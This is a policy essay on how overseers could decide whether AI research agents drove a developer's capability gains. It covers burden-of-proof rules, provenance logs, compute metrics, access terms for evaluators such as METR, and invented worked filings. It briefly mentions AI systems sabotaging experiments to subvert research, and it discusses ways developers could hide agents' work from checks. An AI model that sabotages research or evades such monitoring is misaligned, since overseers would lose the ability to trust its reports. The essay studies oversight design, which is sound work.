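Importers now win less often. In early figures from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Sees Recent Increase*, CBP had released 1,323 shipments and denied 490, so importers had won 73% of the decided cases. About half of the total was still pending. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that CBP stopped roughly 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year and that only about 6.5% of them eventually entered the country. CBP may have become better at choosing suspicious shipments, or importers may have stopped trying to get their goods released. The figures can't show which explanation is right or how many of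 the blocked goods involved forced labour.

*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) explains that an importer can get goods released either by showing that they fall outside the Act or by accepting that the Act applies and rebutting the presumption. In August 2022, about six weeks after the presumption took effect, no importer had rebutted it, according to International Trade Today's *No Importers Have Overcome UFLPA Rebuttable Presumption So Far, CBP Official Says* (2022). CBP's public data still don't distinguish between the two kinds of release, so they don't show how often importers manage to rebut the presumption. An attribution rule should offer both routes too, but count them separately. A developer could show that the supposed jump came from a broken benchmark, or accept that the jump was real and prove another cause.

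The clearest benefit is that companies now produce evidence that didn't exist before. Importers have traced their suppliers back to raw materials, and in a 2023 KPMG survey cited by CSIS, 69% of companies were checking suppliers against the government list. One German carmaker told CBP that some of its cars contained a part from a listed supplier, and replaced the part while the cars waited in port. Hay and Spier's model leaves out this benefit because the evidence in it exists from the start. The benefit strengthens the case for putting the burden on developers, since a developer that expects to face a presumption will plan its ablations in advance.

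The burden may fall more heavily on smaller companies. Harris Sliwoski's *The UFLPA and Small American Importers* points out that a large corporation can sometimes investigate its whole supply chain, while a small importer may account for too little of its factory's business to demand records. Based on the totals above, the average blocked shipment was worth about $90,000, and the average for all the others was about $420,000. Larger importers may be better at proving their case, though the difference could also come from the kinds of goods involved.

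Small AI developers could also object that they can't pay for ablations. Rerunning a small model costs less than rerunning a large one, but lawyers and auditors cost a small company almost as much as a large one. If lawyers and auditors cost $3 million, proving the cause of a gain from a $2 million run by repeating the run once costs $5 million, or 250% of the original run. For a $500 million run, the total is about 101%. A rule could exempt developers that use less than a certain amount of compute, including the compute that runs their research agents. An exemption based on headcount would be a mistake, because it would cover a company with twenty people and a million agents.

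Complete proof can also be too much to ask. McAllister and colleagues warn that missing documents from a single supplier can undermine an importer's attempt to rebut the presumption. In a case described in International Trade Today's *Importers Say CBP Often Silent on Why UFLPA Detentions Were Overturned* (2023), a customs broker said CBP had excluded a client's goods because the importer "failed to request exception", although it had requested one, and then refused to issue a corrected notice. This is only the broker's account. Still, an importer that doesn't know why it lost can't prepare better evidence next time. A body overseeing AI research should have to give reasons for its decisions, and a gap in the evidence for one improvement shouldn't determine its decisions about the others.

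Some of the trade moved elsewhere. CSIS reports that the BBC found Chinese tomatoes in paste sold as Italian in Britain and the EU, but none in the Italian packages it tested in the United States. Leading Chinese makers of solar modules have set up separate production lines for the American market. AI companies could do something similar by keeping a well-documented research team in the regulated country and running agents through a subsidiary abroad. An attribution rule can reduce this by covering the whole corporate group and any model the group sells in the country. The rule can't reach a foreign company that doesn't need that market, which is a drawback of any strict limit adopted by one country.

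The presumption also depends on enforcement. CBP stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) describes the past year's detention figures as comparatively subdued. Enforcement may now be recovering. In August 2026, officials added 43 entities to the list, its largest expansion so far, according to Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026).

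The EU AI Act has a simpler presumption about AI models. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that, exceptionally, its model doesn't pose such risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the extra duties apply.

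A provider can estimate before training begins how much compute it will use, and so whether it will face the presumption. The amount of compute is also much harder to dispute than the cause of a gain. But a fixed threshold becomes less informative over time. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, in two years 10²⁵ calculations will train a model that would need about 12 times as many today. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it, so staying under 10²⁵ doesn't prove that a model is safe. Regulators need the same powers under an attribution rule, or developers will treat its triggers as the limit.

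The EU example supports using a trigger that is easy to measure. It provides little evidence about whether rebuttal works, because the Commission doesn't appear to have published how many providers have tried to rebut the presumption.

### Crediting AI with a fixed share

An overseer could avoid most arguments about cause by crediting AI with, say, 40% of every gain unless the developer proves a smaller share. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply roughly that share. If the limit on gains credited to AI were 8 points, any developer that gained more than 20 points would exceed it unless it could prove that AI had contributed no more than 8.

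This is quick and predictable. It avoids a sudden change in the burden of proof when a trigger appears, and developers far from the limit don't have to prove anything.

But developers will use the default only when it helps them. American taxpayers can deduct either a standard amount or their eligible expenses from their income, and most choose whichever is larger. A developer whose AI produced 70% of a 19-point gain would accept the default, because the overseer would then count 7.6 points instead of the true 13.3. Letting the overseer prove a higher share would help only if it had the evidence, and the default was supposed to avoid the need for that evidence.

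The default also defeats much of the limit's purpose, because a developer that accepts 40% can replace more of its researchers with agents without increasing its assumed share. The rule then limits total progress to 20 points, except for developers that can prove a lower share. A default of 70% would catch more heavy users of agents but force many more developers to pay for proof.

Either version could discourage safety research. Suppose agents help a team find out why a model misleads its users, and the repair also raises the model's scores by 2 points. The default adds 0.8 points to the developer's total, so a developer close to the limit might postpone the repair. Much work on monitoring and testing wouldn't raise the scores, so the rule wouldn't count it. Exempting anything labelled "safety" would invite the relabelling that economists found in Chinese research spending. It would be better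 to let safety work continue after a developer crosses the limit. IFP's version of pacing would move resources towards such work once a developer passed a threshold.

### Reading missing records against whoever should have kept them

The last design applies only when evidence is missing. If the rule required a developer to keep its research agents' logs and the logs for one improvement are missing, the overseer assumes they would have shown a large AI contribution. The developer can still prove otherwise with other evidence.

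A presumption against developers whose logs are missing works best as an addition to a rule that requires developers to hand over their logs. Without the presumption, a developer may be better off losing its logs than handing them over. Courts similarly presume that someone looking after another person's goods was careless if the goods are damaged, because the keeper has better access to evidence of what happened.

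Drawing inferences from missing records could lead to false findings against careful developers that keep few. A twelve-person company, for example, may discuss its ideas in person and write little down. The overseer should therefore hold a missing record against a developer only if the rule specifically required it at the time, and only when judging the improvement it concerns. If logs are missing for 3 of 12 improvements, the developer may lose on those 3, but the overseer should judge the other 9 on their own evidence.

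Accidental loss of records should be treated differently from deliberate destruction. Since 2015, American federal courts have been able to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. That protects honest parties, but an overseer that had to prove intent every time a log vanished could seldom use the rule. A workable compromise is to make the developer prove the cause of the improvement after any loss of records, and to credit the whole improvement to AI only if the developer destroyed them deliberately.

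The same rule should apply to the overseer. If a developer submits its logs on time and the overseer loses them, the overseer shouldn't benefit from the gap. If the overseer promised to run a test and never did, the missing result shouldn't count against the developer.

### Limiting pace or compute instead

Given these difficulties, a rule-writer might reasonably give up on attribution, since two of the main worries don't depend on it. Defences could fall behind fast progress even if the speed came from more chips, and people could lose oversight of research done by agents even at normal speed. A limit on total pace addresses the first worry, and rules about who does and understands the research address the second.

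A limit on total pace would make most of the evidence about cause unnecessary. It wouldn't matter who had an idea, whether a reviewer understood the code or which input the developer credited first. The overseer would still have to measure pace, which is hard. METR's analyses of the same company gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Developers would also have more reason to manipulate the tests used to measure pace if those tests alone decided whether they had complied.

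The limit would also catch a developer that bought far more chips, and it would miss one whose AI was doing much of the research during a chip shortage. Missing the second developer matters most to people who worry about a feedback loop.

A compute limit is easier to enforce, since an overseer can check chips and electricity before a model exists. But it wouldn't restrict progress from better algorithms, which is what AI research agents would provide. It might even make AI-assisted research more attractive, because more efficient algorithms would be the main way left to improve. An overseer could also cap the compute that runs research agents, but each new generation of agents would do more with the same amount.

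Attribution could remain as a defence instead of a requirement. The rule would limit total pace, and a developer that exceeded the limit could avoid some of the duties by proving that a one-off increase in compute had caused the excess. The overseer would have to prove only the pace, and the developer would have to prove a positive claim about chips it had bought and metered. This rule would still miss a developer if a compute shortage hid its gains from AI. Catching that developer would require a separate trigger based on how much research its AI agents were doing.

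## Records, access and penalties that make the proof possible

A developer that has to prove in December what caused a capability gain in May needs logs from May, so assigning the burden of proof helps little if nobody kept them. The overseer also needs permission to read the logs, and the developer has to face penalties for false entries.

### What a provenance record should contain

A provenance record is a log, kept as the work happens, of which people and AI systems produced an idea, a piece of code or an experiment. To be useful under an attribution limit, it should first link every code change and experiment to the AI sessions behind it. The coding tool can do this automatically by attaching the session's identifier, the model's name and the instructions the model received. Chan and colleagues mention a standard that Cursor, a coding-tool company, has proposed for labelling AI-written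 code. They also note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's.

Some links will be missing by accident, as when a researcher asks a chatbot on her phone and types in the answer. A developer could also have agents save code to a shared folder and let employees submit it under their own names. To check, the overseer can draw 100 random changes labelled as human work and search the saved sessions for matching text. If none match, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such changes have a match. The search will miss ideas that someone took from an agent and rewrote.

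The record also needs a dated log of ideas, showing who or what proposed each one. Sending the overseer a digital fingerprint of the log every evening makes it harder for staff to backdate entries. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but the log would no longer match it if anyone later changed a word. Staff could still write a false entry on the day, or log 400 vague ideas such as "improve the data order" so that almost anything an agent discovers matches one of them. Each entry should therefore state a specific change and its expected effect, and the overseer should check how many entries staff ever tested.

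The developer should record each experiment's chip-hours and purpose, and whether a person or an agent launched it. Comparing the total chip-hours with the cloud bill catches missing experiments, but not research labelled as product testing, because relabelling leaves the total unchanged. So the overseer has to inspect some of the jobs labelled as product testing. If a tenth of them are really research, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one research job.

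These checks still rely on the company's own meters. IFP wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. If that works, an overseer might eventually be able to confirm compute figures without trusting the developer's records.

### A forecast filed before training

In the last part of the record, filed before a large training run, the developer states how much it expects the model to improve and why. A developer that has already seen the gain can choose the most convenient baseline. Similarly, medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance because someone who has seen the results can choose which outcome to call the main one.

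An accurate forecast of a model's total gain doesn't confirm what caused it. Suppose a developer predicts a gain of 16 points, 6 of which would have come without AI help, and the model gains exactly 16. The estimate of 6 could still be wrong. The filing should therefore include predictions that a rerun could test, such as the score without a particular AI-made component.

The overseer doesn't have the resources to test every prediction, but it can choose which ones to test at random after training ends. If each filing lists ten components and one of the predictions is false, rerunning two components at random has a 20% chance of including the false one. Over four such filings, the chance of including at least one false prediction is 59%. The developer has to write all its predictions without knowing which ones the overseer will test.

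A developer could also protect itself with a very wide forecast, such as "AI will contribute between 2 and 15 points". Counting the top of the range against the limit would punish honest uncertainty, which is common before a run. It seems fairer to accept wide ranges at first and expect them to narrow as the developer gains experience. Plans also change during training, so the developer should be able to amend the forecast as long as it keeps the original.

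Linking sessions and metering compute are mostly automatic, but the idea log takes staff time. If 500 researchers each spend ten minutes of an eight-hour day on it, the developer loses about ten full-time researchers' work. That is a small cost for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute. Researchers may still reasonably dislike having their half-formed ideas on file.

### Figures from payroll and the compute bill

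A complete provenance record would take months to read, so an overseer also needs a few broad figures that are hard to change by relabelling one project. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and several draw on data that companies already keep for other reasons. The table shows the metrics most useful for checking an attribution.

| Metric | What a change could mean | What could distort it | Do Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments? |
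| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How research compute is divided between activities | More chips running internal models suggests more automation | Research agents' work filed under another activity | Yes |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A rising share could mean that AI is replacing staff | A larger training run or a change in pay | Yes |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff increasingly adopt AI proposals without much change | Staff understating AI's role to protect their reputations | Yes |
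| How researchers spend their time | Less time coding and more time directing AI | Thinking that happens away from a screen | No |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people doing the same work suggests automation | Funding, strategy and the job market | No |

They also recommend confidential reporting of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, such as by sabotaging an experiment. Such incidents matter for safety but provide little evidence about what caused a gain.

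The spending figures are hard to fake because they have to agree with the company's accounts, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on researchers, so compute is 80% of the total. The next year it spends $18 billion on compute and still $2 billion on researchers, and the share rises to 90%. Research agents may have used the extra compute, or the company may have trained a bigger model. If it had also doubled its researchers' pay, the share would have been 82%, with no change in who did the work.

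Headcount can also be misleading, because a company could hire more people while AI's contribution grows. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, since AI makes each researcher more productive.

Several metrics together can make a false account of the AI-attributable gain hard to sustain, though no single metric can measure that gain. Suppose a developer reports that AI's contribution fell from 8 points to 4, while research agents' share of its compute rose from 10% to 30% and its researchers spent half as much time writing code. The agents may have wasted compute on bad experiments, but the developer should have to show that.

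Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect the sensitive figures as industry-wide totals. These totals would help policymakers follow the general trend, but an overseer judging one company needs that company's figures. Chan and colleagues also suggest asking about AI's role in a decision as part of the approval process for training runs. That is a good time to ask, because nobody yet knows how large the gain will be or whether it will put the company over a limit.

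### What METR was allowed to see

The terms of METR's two reviews of Anthropic's automated-research claims determined how much METR could check and tell the public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the first, in which a small team began work on March 6 and sent Anthropic its final text on April 27. The team received a non-public document with some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, an internal review of the risk report, and the questions from the staff survey.

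Reading the survey questions showed weaknesses in the survey. The most reassuring answer to the main question was that Opus 4.6 had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Staff also read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and METR thought the survey's title and introduction might push people towards answers that ruled the level out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure in its follow-up conversations with staff, but it couldn't check this because it saw only summaries of them.

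Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. METR says this was because the process was still a pilot, and that it wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions. A veto can mislead the public even if the company never uses it, because readers don't know whether the reviewer softened its criticism to get the review published. Here the veto seems to have done little harm. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR publish a review that called the company's evidence inadequate. METR was also free to say publicly that it was conducting the review, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

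By the autumn, METR had far more access, but Anthropic's redactions left it much less free to explain what it had found. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it says some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. thezvi points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the speed-up would last.

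An overseer should therefore write the terms of access before the review starts. The terms should give the overseer the raw data and survey questions, let it choose whom to interview, and allow it to publish its conclusion without the company's consent. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard and still have no way to check what caused a gain. A more demanding proposal by Brundage and colleagues has four levels of assurance and, from the second level up, calls for auditors to have deep access for months and the authority to interview staff.

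### Trade secrets and public checking

Anthropic argues for secrecy partly on safety grounds. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as writing that helping rivals go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. An overseer has to take this seriously, since a rule meant to slow AI-led improvement shouldn't require a company to teach its rivals how to achieve it. But the argument is much stronger for methods than for totals, so the rule could require developers to publish the estimate and its range while keeping the reasons confidential. KSL reports that redactions limited how precisely METR could describe even its estimates of the acceleration.

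Evaluators who work permanently inside the company could check the confidential reasons. They could watch staff approve a training run and see projects that the developer later dropped, which a visitor would probably miss. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, and McCandlish says that arrangement is separate from METR's review. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors at power plants partly for that reason. Funding can also affect evaluators' independence. KSL reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An industry levy could pay evaluators without letting any company choose them or cut off their funding.

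Inspection in a secure room would reveal less. American patent lawyers often examine a rival company's source code in such a room, on a computer with no internet connection and strict limits on printing. An overseer could read sensitive logs there and take out only its conclusions. It would need good software in the room, since nobody can read millions of agent sessions one at a time. Its experts also couldn't easily consult colleagues about what they had seen.

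A second reviewer could check the redactions. METR has already done a version of this for Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, where it could judge what Anthropic had removed from its own reports. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the 2025 pilot report, and METR (2026) describes reviewing an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6. In November, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, so someone other than METR would have had to judge those redactions. The second reviewer would read both versions and publish an opinion on whether each redaction was necessary and whether the public version misled readers. Judges do something similar when they privately review secret government documents to decide whether the public may see them.

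Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, so using all three methods for every improvement would be excessive. Embedded evaluators could handle routine checks, and the developer could keep its most valuable techniques in the secure room. The second reviewer would be needed only when a developer redacts evidence that its attribution depends on. Redactions could expire after, say, two years, unless the developer shows that publishing the information would still be dangerous.

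### What the law can compel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) also may not make such statements about whether they are following their published safety framework. The Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

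A false statement about the cause of a gain would break this law only if it also misled people about one of those subjects. A developer that falsely credited a jump to human insight might argue that its statement did not concern catastrophic risk. The Act defines that risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviour. The ban on false statements about the framework is more promising, but Anthropic and OpenAI both comply with the Act through documents separate from their voluntary policies. The ban may therefore not cover a false claim to be under a voluntary threshold.

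SB 53 covers internal use. Large developers must explain in their framework how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, and regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. An attribution rule could copy these redaction rules, as long as an overseer could read the full version.

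The Act's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knows that agents, not people, found a training method may not be one of them. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but breaking a voluntary company policy usually doesn't break the law. An attribution rule should protect anyone with relevant knowledge, including contractors. IFP asks Congress for whistleblower protections as part of a transparency law on automated AI research.

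Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Act's maximum penalty is $1 million, and the smallest deterrent fine in the earlier example was 100 times that.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles the California law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits, which could be more useful than a ban on false statements because someone would have to look at the evidence. An audit would catch a false attribution only if the auditor had to test the company's figures. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own procedures could approve a wrong figure.

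The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, demand documents and information from their providers, and evaluate the models, if necessary with access to source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. For a developer with $60 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, which in the earlier model is enough to remove the profit from lying if the chance of being caught is above one in three.

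The Commission can use these powers against a false statement about the cause of a gain only if it asked about the cause and the question was relevant to the provider's duties under the Act. Providers must document how much compute they used to train a model, but they don't have to report why it improved. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so it might not cover a model that only the company's own researchers use.

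The California, New York and EU laws do not expressly ban false attribution. A rule that bans it should also require developers to state how much of a capability gain is attributable to AI. Otherwise a developer could avoid the offence by never giving a figure.

### Comparing reports with statements to investors

Under securities law, people who buy shares in a developer's offering can sue over a false registration statement without proving that the developer meant to deceive them. Forecasts in an initial public offering have less legal protection than those in later filings, because the usual safe harbour for forward-looking statements doesn't apply.

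The law also covers false claims to investors outside a formal filing, though private investors then generally have to prove intent or recklessness. In 2024 two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. These small settlements show that regulators will act when a company overstates AI's role. A company that understates it faces less legal risk, since investors lose money mainly when a false statement inflates the share price. A hidden threshold crossing could still be material to investors if it might stop the company's research.

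An overseer should collect what the developer has told investors, customers, recruits and regulators, and record the period, models and kind of work each statement covers. For example, a claim that AI leads a quarter of research tasks is compatible with a report that AI caused 40% of the gain, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of progress. If two statements about the same thing still conflict, the overseer should ask the developer to explain the difference in writing and provide the calculations behind both.

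Some company statements are also stronger evidence than others. Lawyers tend to list every plausible danger in a filing's risk warnings, because a warning protects the company if something goes wrong. "We may soon cross our threshold" is therefore weaker evidence than a statement that the company has crossed it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic eventually made the second kind of statement. Sales claims deserve even less weight than warnings unless figures support them.

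An unexplained inconsistency is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which statement is false. Suppose 10% of attribution reports are wrong, and 60% of the wrong ones conflict with something the company told investors. Suppose 20% of correct reports also conflict, because the statements were written for different audiences or worded carelessly. A report with a conflict then has a 25% chance of being wrong. That justifies ordering a rerun or reading the logs, though the report is still probably right.

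Agreement between the two statements is even weaker evidence, because the same communications team may have written both from the same mistaken estimate. If overseers fined companies for every inconsistency, lawyers would make the statements vaguer until they no longer conflicted. Overseers should penalize only false figures and refusals to explain a difference, so that developers still have some reason to tell investors something specific.

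## One filing judged under three burden-of-proof rules

Suppose a company, Developer A, reports a 16-point capability gain for July to September. Its filing credits 4 points to AI and the other 12 to a large chip purchase and its staff's ideas. The limit is 8 AI-attributable points per period. This filing and that of Developer B, a more careful company discussed later, are both invented.

### Three checks on Developer A

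The overseer first estimates how much of the gain came from the components that Developer A's AI agents had written. Developer A trained two small models without those components, and each scored 4 points lower than the same model with them. The overseer asks for a third test at a larger size, where the loss is closer to 5 points. The increase could be noise, in which case Developer A's figure of 4 is about right, or it could be the start of a trend, in which case the loss at full size might be as high as 10. Nobody has run the test at full size, so the overseer records a range of 4 to 10, with a midpoint of 7.

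This range exists only because the test is missing. The order of crediting doesn't matter, because the rule counts the total gain minus what the company would have gained without AI. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that staff couldn't have written the components themselves in time. The overseer also can't rule out a one-off cause from how long the speed-up has lasted, because Developer A's filing covers only three months.

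Next the overseer checks the dates. Developer A's agents found a better training schedule, and an internal test on September 18 showed that it added 2 points. The company saved these for its next filing because customers got the improved model in October, but the rule dates a gain from the first internal test, so the points belong in this period. The total gain rises to 18 points, and the range attributed to AI moves to 6 to 12, with a midpoint of 9.

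Using the release date could easily be an honest mistake if the form didn't specify which date to use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) puts coverage dates and unreleased models under separate headings, and a filing form could do the same.

The last check is on approvals. The company credited 1 point to a researcher who had approved a new ordering of the training data. She approved it in under a minute, according to the log. She can't say what she would have tried without the agent's proposal, and nobody wrote down the idea before the agent's first result. The quick approval alone wouldn't prove much, but together these facts suggest that the gain wouldn't have arrived in this period without AI. The ablations didn't measure this gain because the company had labelled the change as human work and left it in every run. The overseer therefore adds 1 to both ends of the range, which becomes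 7 to 13, with a midpoint of 10.

The overseer also samples changes that Developer A had credited to AI and finds none that staff had already planned. Without this check, the overseer could have found only errors that favoured the company.

### The rulings on Developer A

Under the first rule, the overseer must show that a crossing is more likely than not. Under the second, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it stayed under 8. On the strict reading used here, the whole range must be under 8. Under the third, the overseer presumes a crossing after a jump in capability combined with heavy AI use. The developer can rebut this only with new ablations that bring the whole range under 8.

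Developer A meets both triggers. It gained 8 points in its best earlier period, and research agents used a third of its research compute. The table assumes that every value in a range is equally likely.

| Evidence so far | Range for AI | Chance that AI's part is above 8 | Overseer must show a crossing | Developer must show it stayed under | Presumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filing alone | 4 | Unknown | Passes | Passes only if the overseer accepts the 4 | Fails |
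| Cause tested | 4 to 10 | 33% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Dates corrected | 6 to 12 | 67% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Approval corrected | 7 to 13 | 83% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under the first rule, the overseer must get both the cause and the date right, because only the two together bring the midpoint above 8. If it tests only the cause, the midpoint is 7 and the filing passes. If it corrects only the date and the approval, it gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the filing passes. If it tests the cause and corrects the approval but misses the date, the range is 5 to 11, and the midpoint of 8 is a tie, which the overseer loses. An overseer with a 70% chance of getting each check right would get both right only 49% of the time.

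A higher standard of proof would make the overseer's job even harder. If the overseer had to be 75% sure of a crossing, the corrected date would leave it 67% sure, and the filing would fail only because of the 1 point from the approval check.

Under the second rule, the filing fails after the first check, when the range reaches 10. The overseer could stop there to save work, but then 2 points of July-to-September progress would stay in the next filing. The developer's record would also credit people with a point that came from AI, which would make the baseline for human progress too high.

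Under the presumption, Developer A fails by default and has to pay for new ablations if it wants a different result. The two corrections already attribute 3 points to AI, so the ablations would have to show that AI contributed less than 5 points to everything else. The company's original figure of 4 would have to be almost exactly right. The second rule leads to the same ruling, but under the presumption the overseer has to show first that the two triggers are met.

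The choice of rule could change the verdict on Anthropic's August risk report. If an overseer had needed to show that a crossing was more likely than not, Anthropic would probably have passed, because, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers leaned towards no crossing. If Anthropic had needed to show clearly that it was under the threshold of 2, it would probably have failed, because METR's figure was 1.97 and METR considered a crossing plausible.

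A single word can also have much of the effect of a burden of proof, as "plausible" does in Anthropic's test for whether automation caused a doubling. If Developer A's limit used that word, a range that reached 10 would count as a crossing, even if the overseer had the burden of proof.

None of these rulings shows that Developer A meant to mislead anyone. It trusted small tests, used a release date and accepted a signature, and all three mistakes helped it. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all three would still favor the company one time in eight. The overseer should correct the figure and apply the duties, but it would need evidence of intent, such as a private estimate of 9, before imposing a fine.

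### Developer B's thin records

Developer B gained 12 points, compared with 10 in its best earlier period. AI contributed 3 of the 12, but neither the company nor the overseer knows that. The company's researchers plan most of their work in conversation and kept few logs, which the rule didn't require at the time. The company files an estimate of 3, and the overseer finds that the records are consistent with anything from 1 to 9.

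If the overseer has to show a crossing, Developer B passes easily, because only an eighth of its range is above 8. If Developer B has to show that its whole range is under 8, it fails, although its true figure is less than half the limit. Under the presumption it passes, because 12 points isn't well above its earlier best. But if it had also bought a lot of chips and gained 16 points, it would probably have met both triggers, like Developer A.

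A looser reading of "clear and convincing" would avoid the mistake. If the company needed to be only 75% sure that it was under the limit, Developer B would pass at 87.5%, while Developer A would still fail. But the 87.5% figure assumes that every value from 1 to 9 is equally likely, and the overseer has little reason to believe that when the range is this wide mostly because the records are thin.

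Something similar happened with Anthropic's February risk report. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence. An overseer that could look only at the report might have ruled against Anthropic even though its conclusion was right.

Developer B can settle the question with two full-size reruns. It first removes only the components that staff are sure AI wrote, and the model loses 2 points. It then also removes every component whose origin nobody can remember, and the model loses 5. The range for AI's part is now 2 to 5 points, so the company passes under all three rules. The second rerun probably removes some human work too and so overstates AI's part, but 5 is still well under the limit. Developer A couldn't rely on this method, because its staff had confidently and wrongly labelled one change as human.

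### Who pays for the test, and when it is worth it

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that Developer B's two reruns cost $50 million each and the duties that follow a crossing cost $900 million. If the company bears the burden of proof, it will fail to meet it without the reruns, so spending $100 million on them is worthwhile if they have better than a one-in-nine chance of clearing the company.

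But the same is true of a company that has probably crossed. Developer A might pay for a test with a 15% chance of success, then try another design if it failed. After enough attempts, one result could be low by luck. The overseer should therefore agree to the design before the run starts and receive the result whatever it is.

If the overseer bears the burden, Developer B has already passed and has no reason to pay for the test, so the overseer has to decide whether it is worth buying with its own money. Suppose, as before, that a real crossing would cause $1.8 billion of harm and that the duties would prevent all of it. An overseer that minimizes expected losses would then impose the duties whenever the chance of a crossing was above 50%. The table shows how much a conclusive test would save on average by preventing wrong decisions.

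| Case | Chance of a crossing | Decision without a test | Average saving from a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer B | 12.5% | No duties | $113 million |
| Developer A, cause tested | 33% | No duties | $300 million |
| Developer A, dates corrected | 67% | Duties | $300 million |
| Developer A, approval corrected | 83% | Duties | $150 million |

A test is worth most when the odds are close to even, and Developer B's chance of a crossing is only 12.5%. Imposing no duties would be a mistake in those cases, at a net cost of $900 million each. Reruns would therefore save an expected $113 million, only slightly more than their price. If the values in its range followed a bell curve with 1 to 9 as the 95% interval, the chance of a crossing would be about 7% and the saving about $64 million. That is less than the reruns would cost, so the overseer should then impose no duties and order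 no reruns.

The answer changes if the rule puts the burden of proof on Developer B and the duties apply by default. The duties would be unnecessary 87.5% of the time, so a test would save $788 million on average. But if the only duty were $90 million of extra monitoring, Developer B would do better to accept it than to spend $100 million avoiding it.

It seems unfair to make an innocent company pay $100 million to prove its innocence. An industry levy could refund the cost when a test clears a developer, which would make developers that expect to pass more willing to be tested. But a guaranteed refund would also reward poor record-keeping, because other companies would pay to reconstruct information that a log could have recorded for very little. The levy should therefore refund only developers that kept the records the rule required. Developer B would qualify, since the rule didn't require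 the missing logs.

Staff time costs much less than the compute. The review of Anthropic took about half a person-year of METR's staff time. If five developers filed quarterly and each filing needed a review that size, the overseer would need about 10 full-time reviewers. According to the Associated Press, METR relies on donations, which would be an unreliable way to fund a legal requirement. The developers' staff time could be harder to supply. thezvi quotes METR as saying that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely spent substantial time on the review and were probably the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration.

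Delay could do more harm than either. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Developer B had to stop work during a six-week rerun, it could lose much of its lead before it was cleared. The overseer should let it continue under monitoring unless the chance of a crossing is high.

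A waiting period would give the company time to run the test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. A six-week rerun would fit into 60 days but not 14, and the company could run it on chips that the new model's research agents would otherwise use.

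### A checklist for the overseer

1. Fix the definition of the gain, the date that counts and the standard of proof before reading the developer's figure. Developer A's 2 late points depended on the date, and Developer B's result depended on how strictly the overseer read "clear and convincing".
2. Ask for ablations at several sizes, and check whether the loss grows. Developer A's 4 became a range of 4 to 10 after one larger test.
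3. Find the first internal test of each improvement that the developer counted just after the period ended. This moved Developer A's midpoint past the limit.
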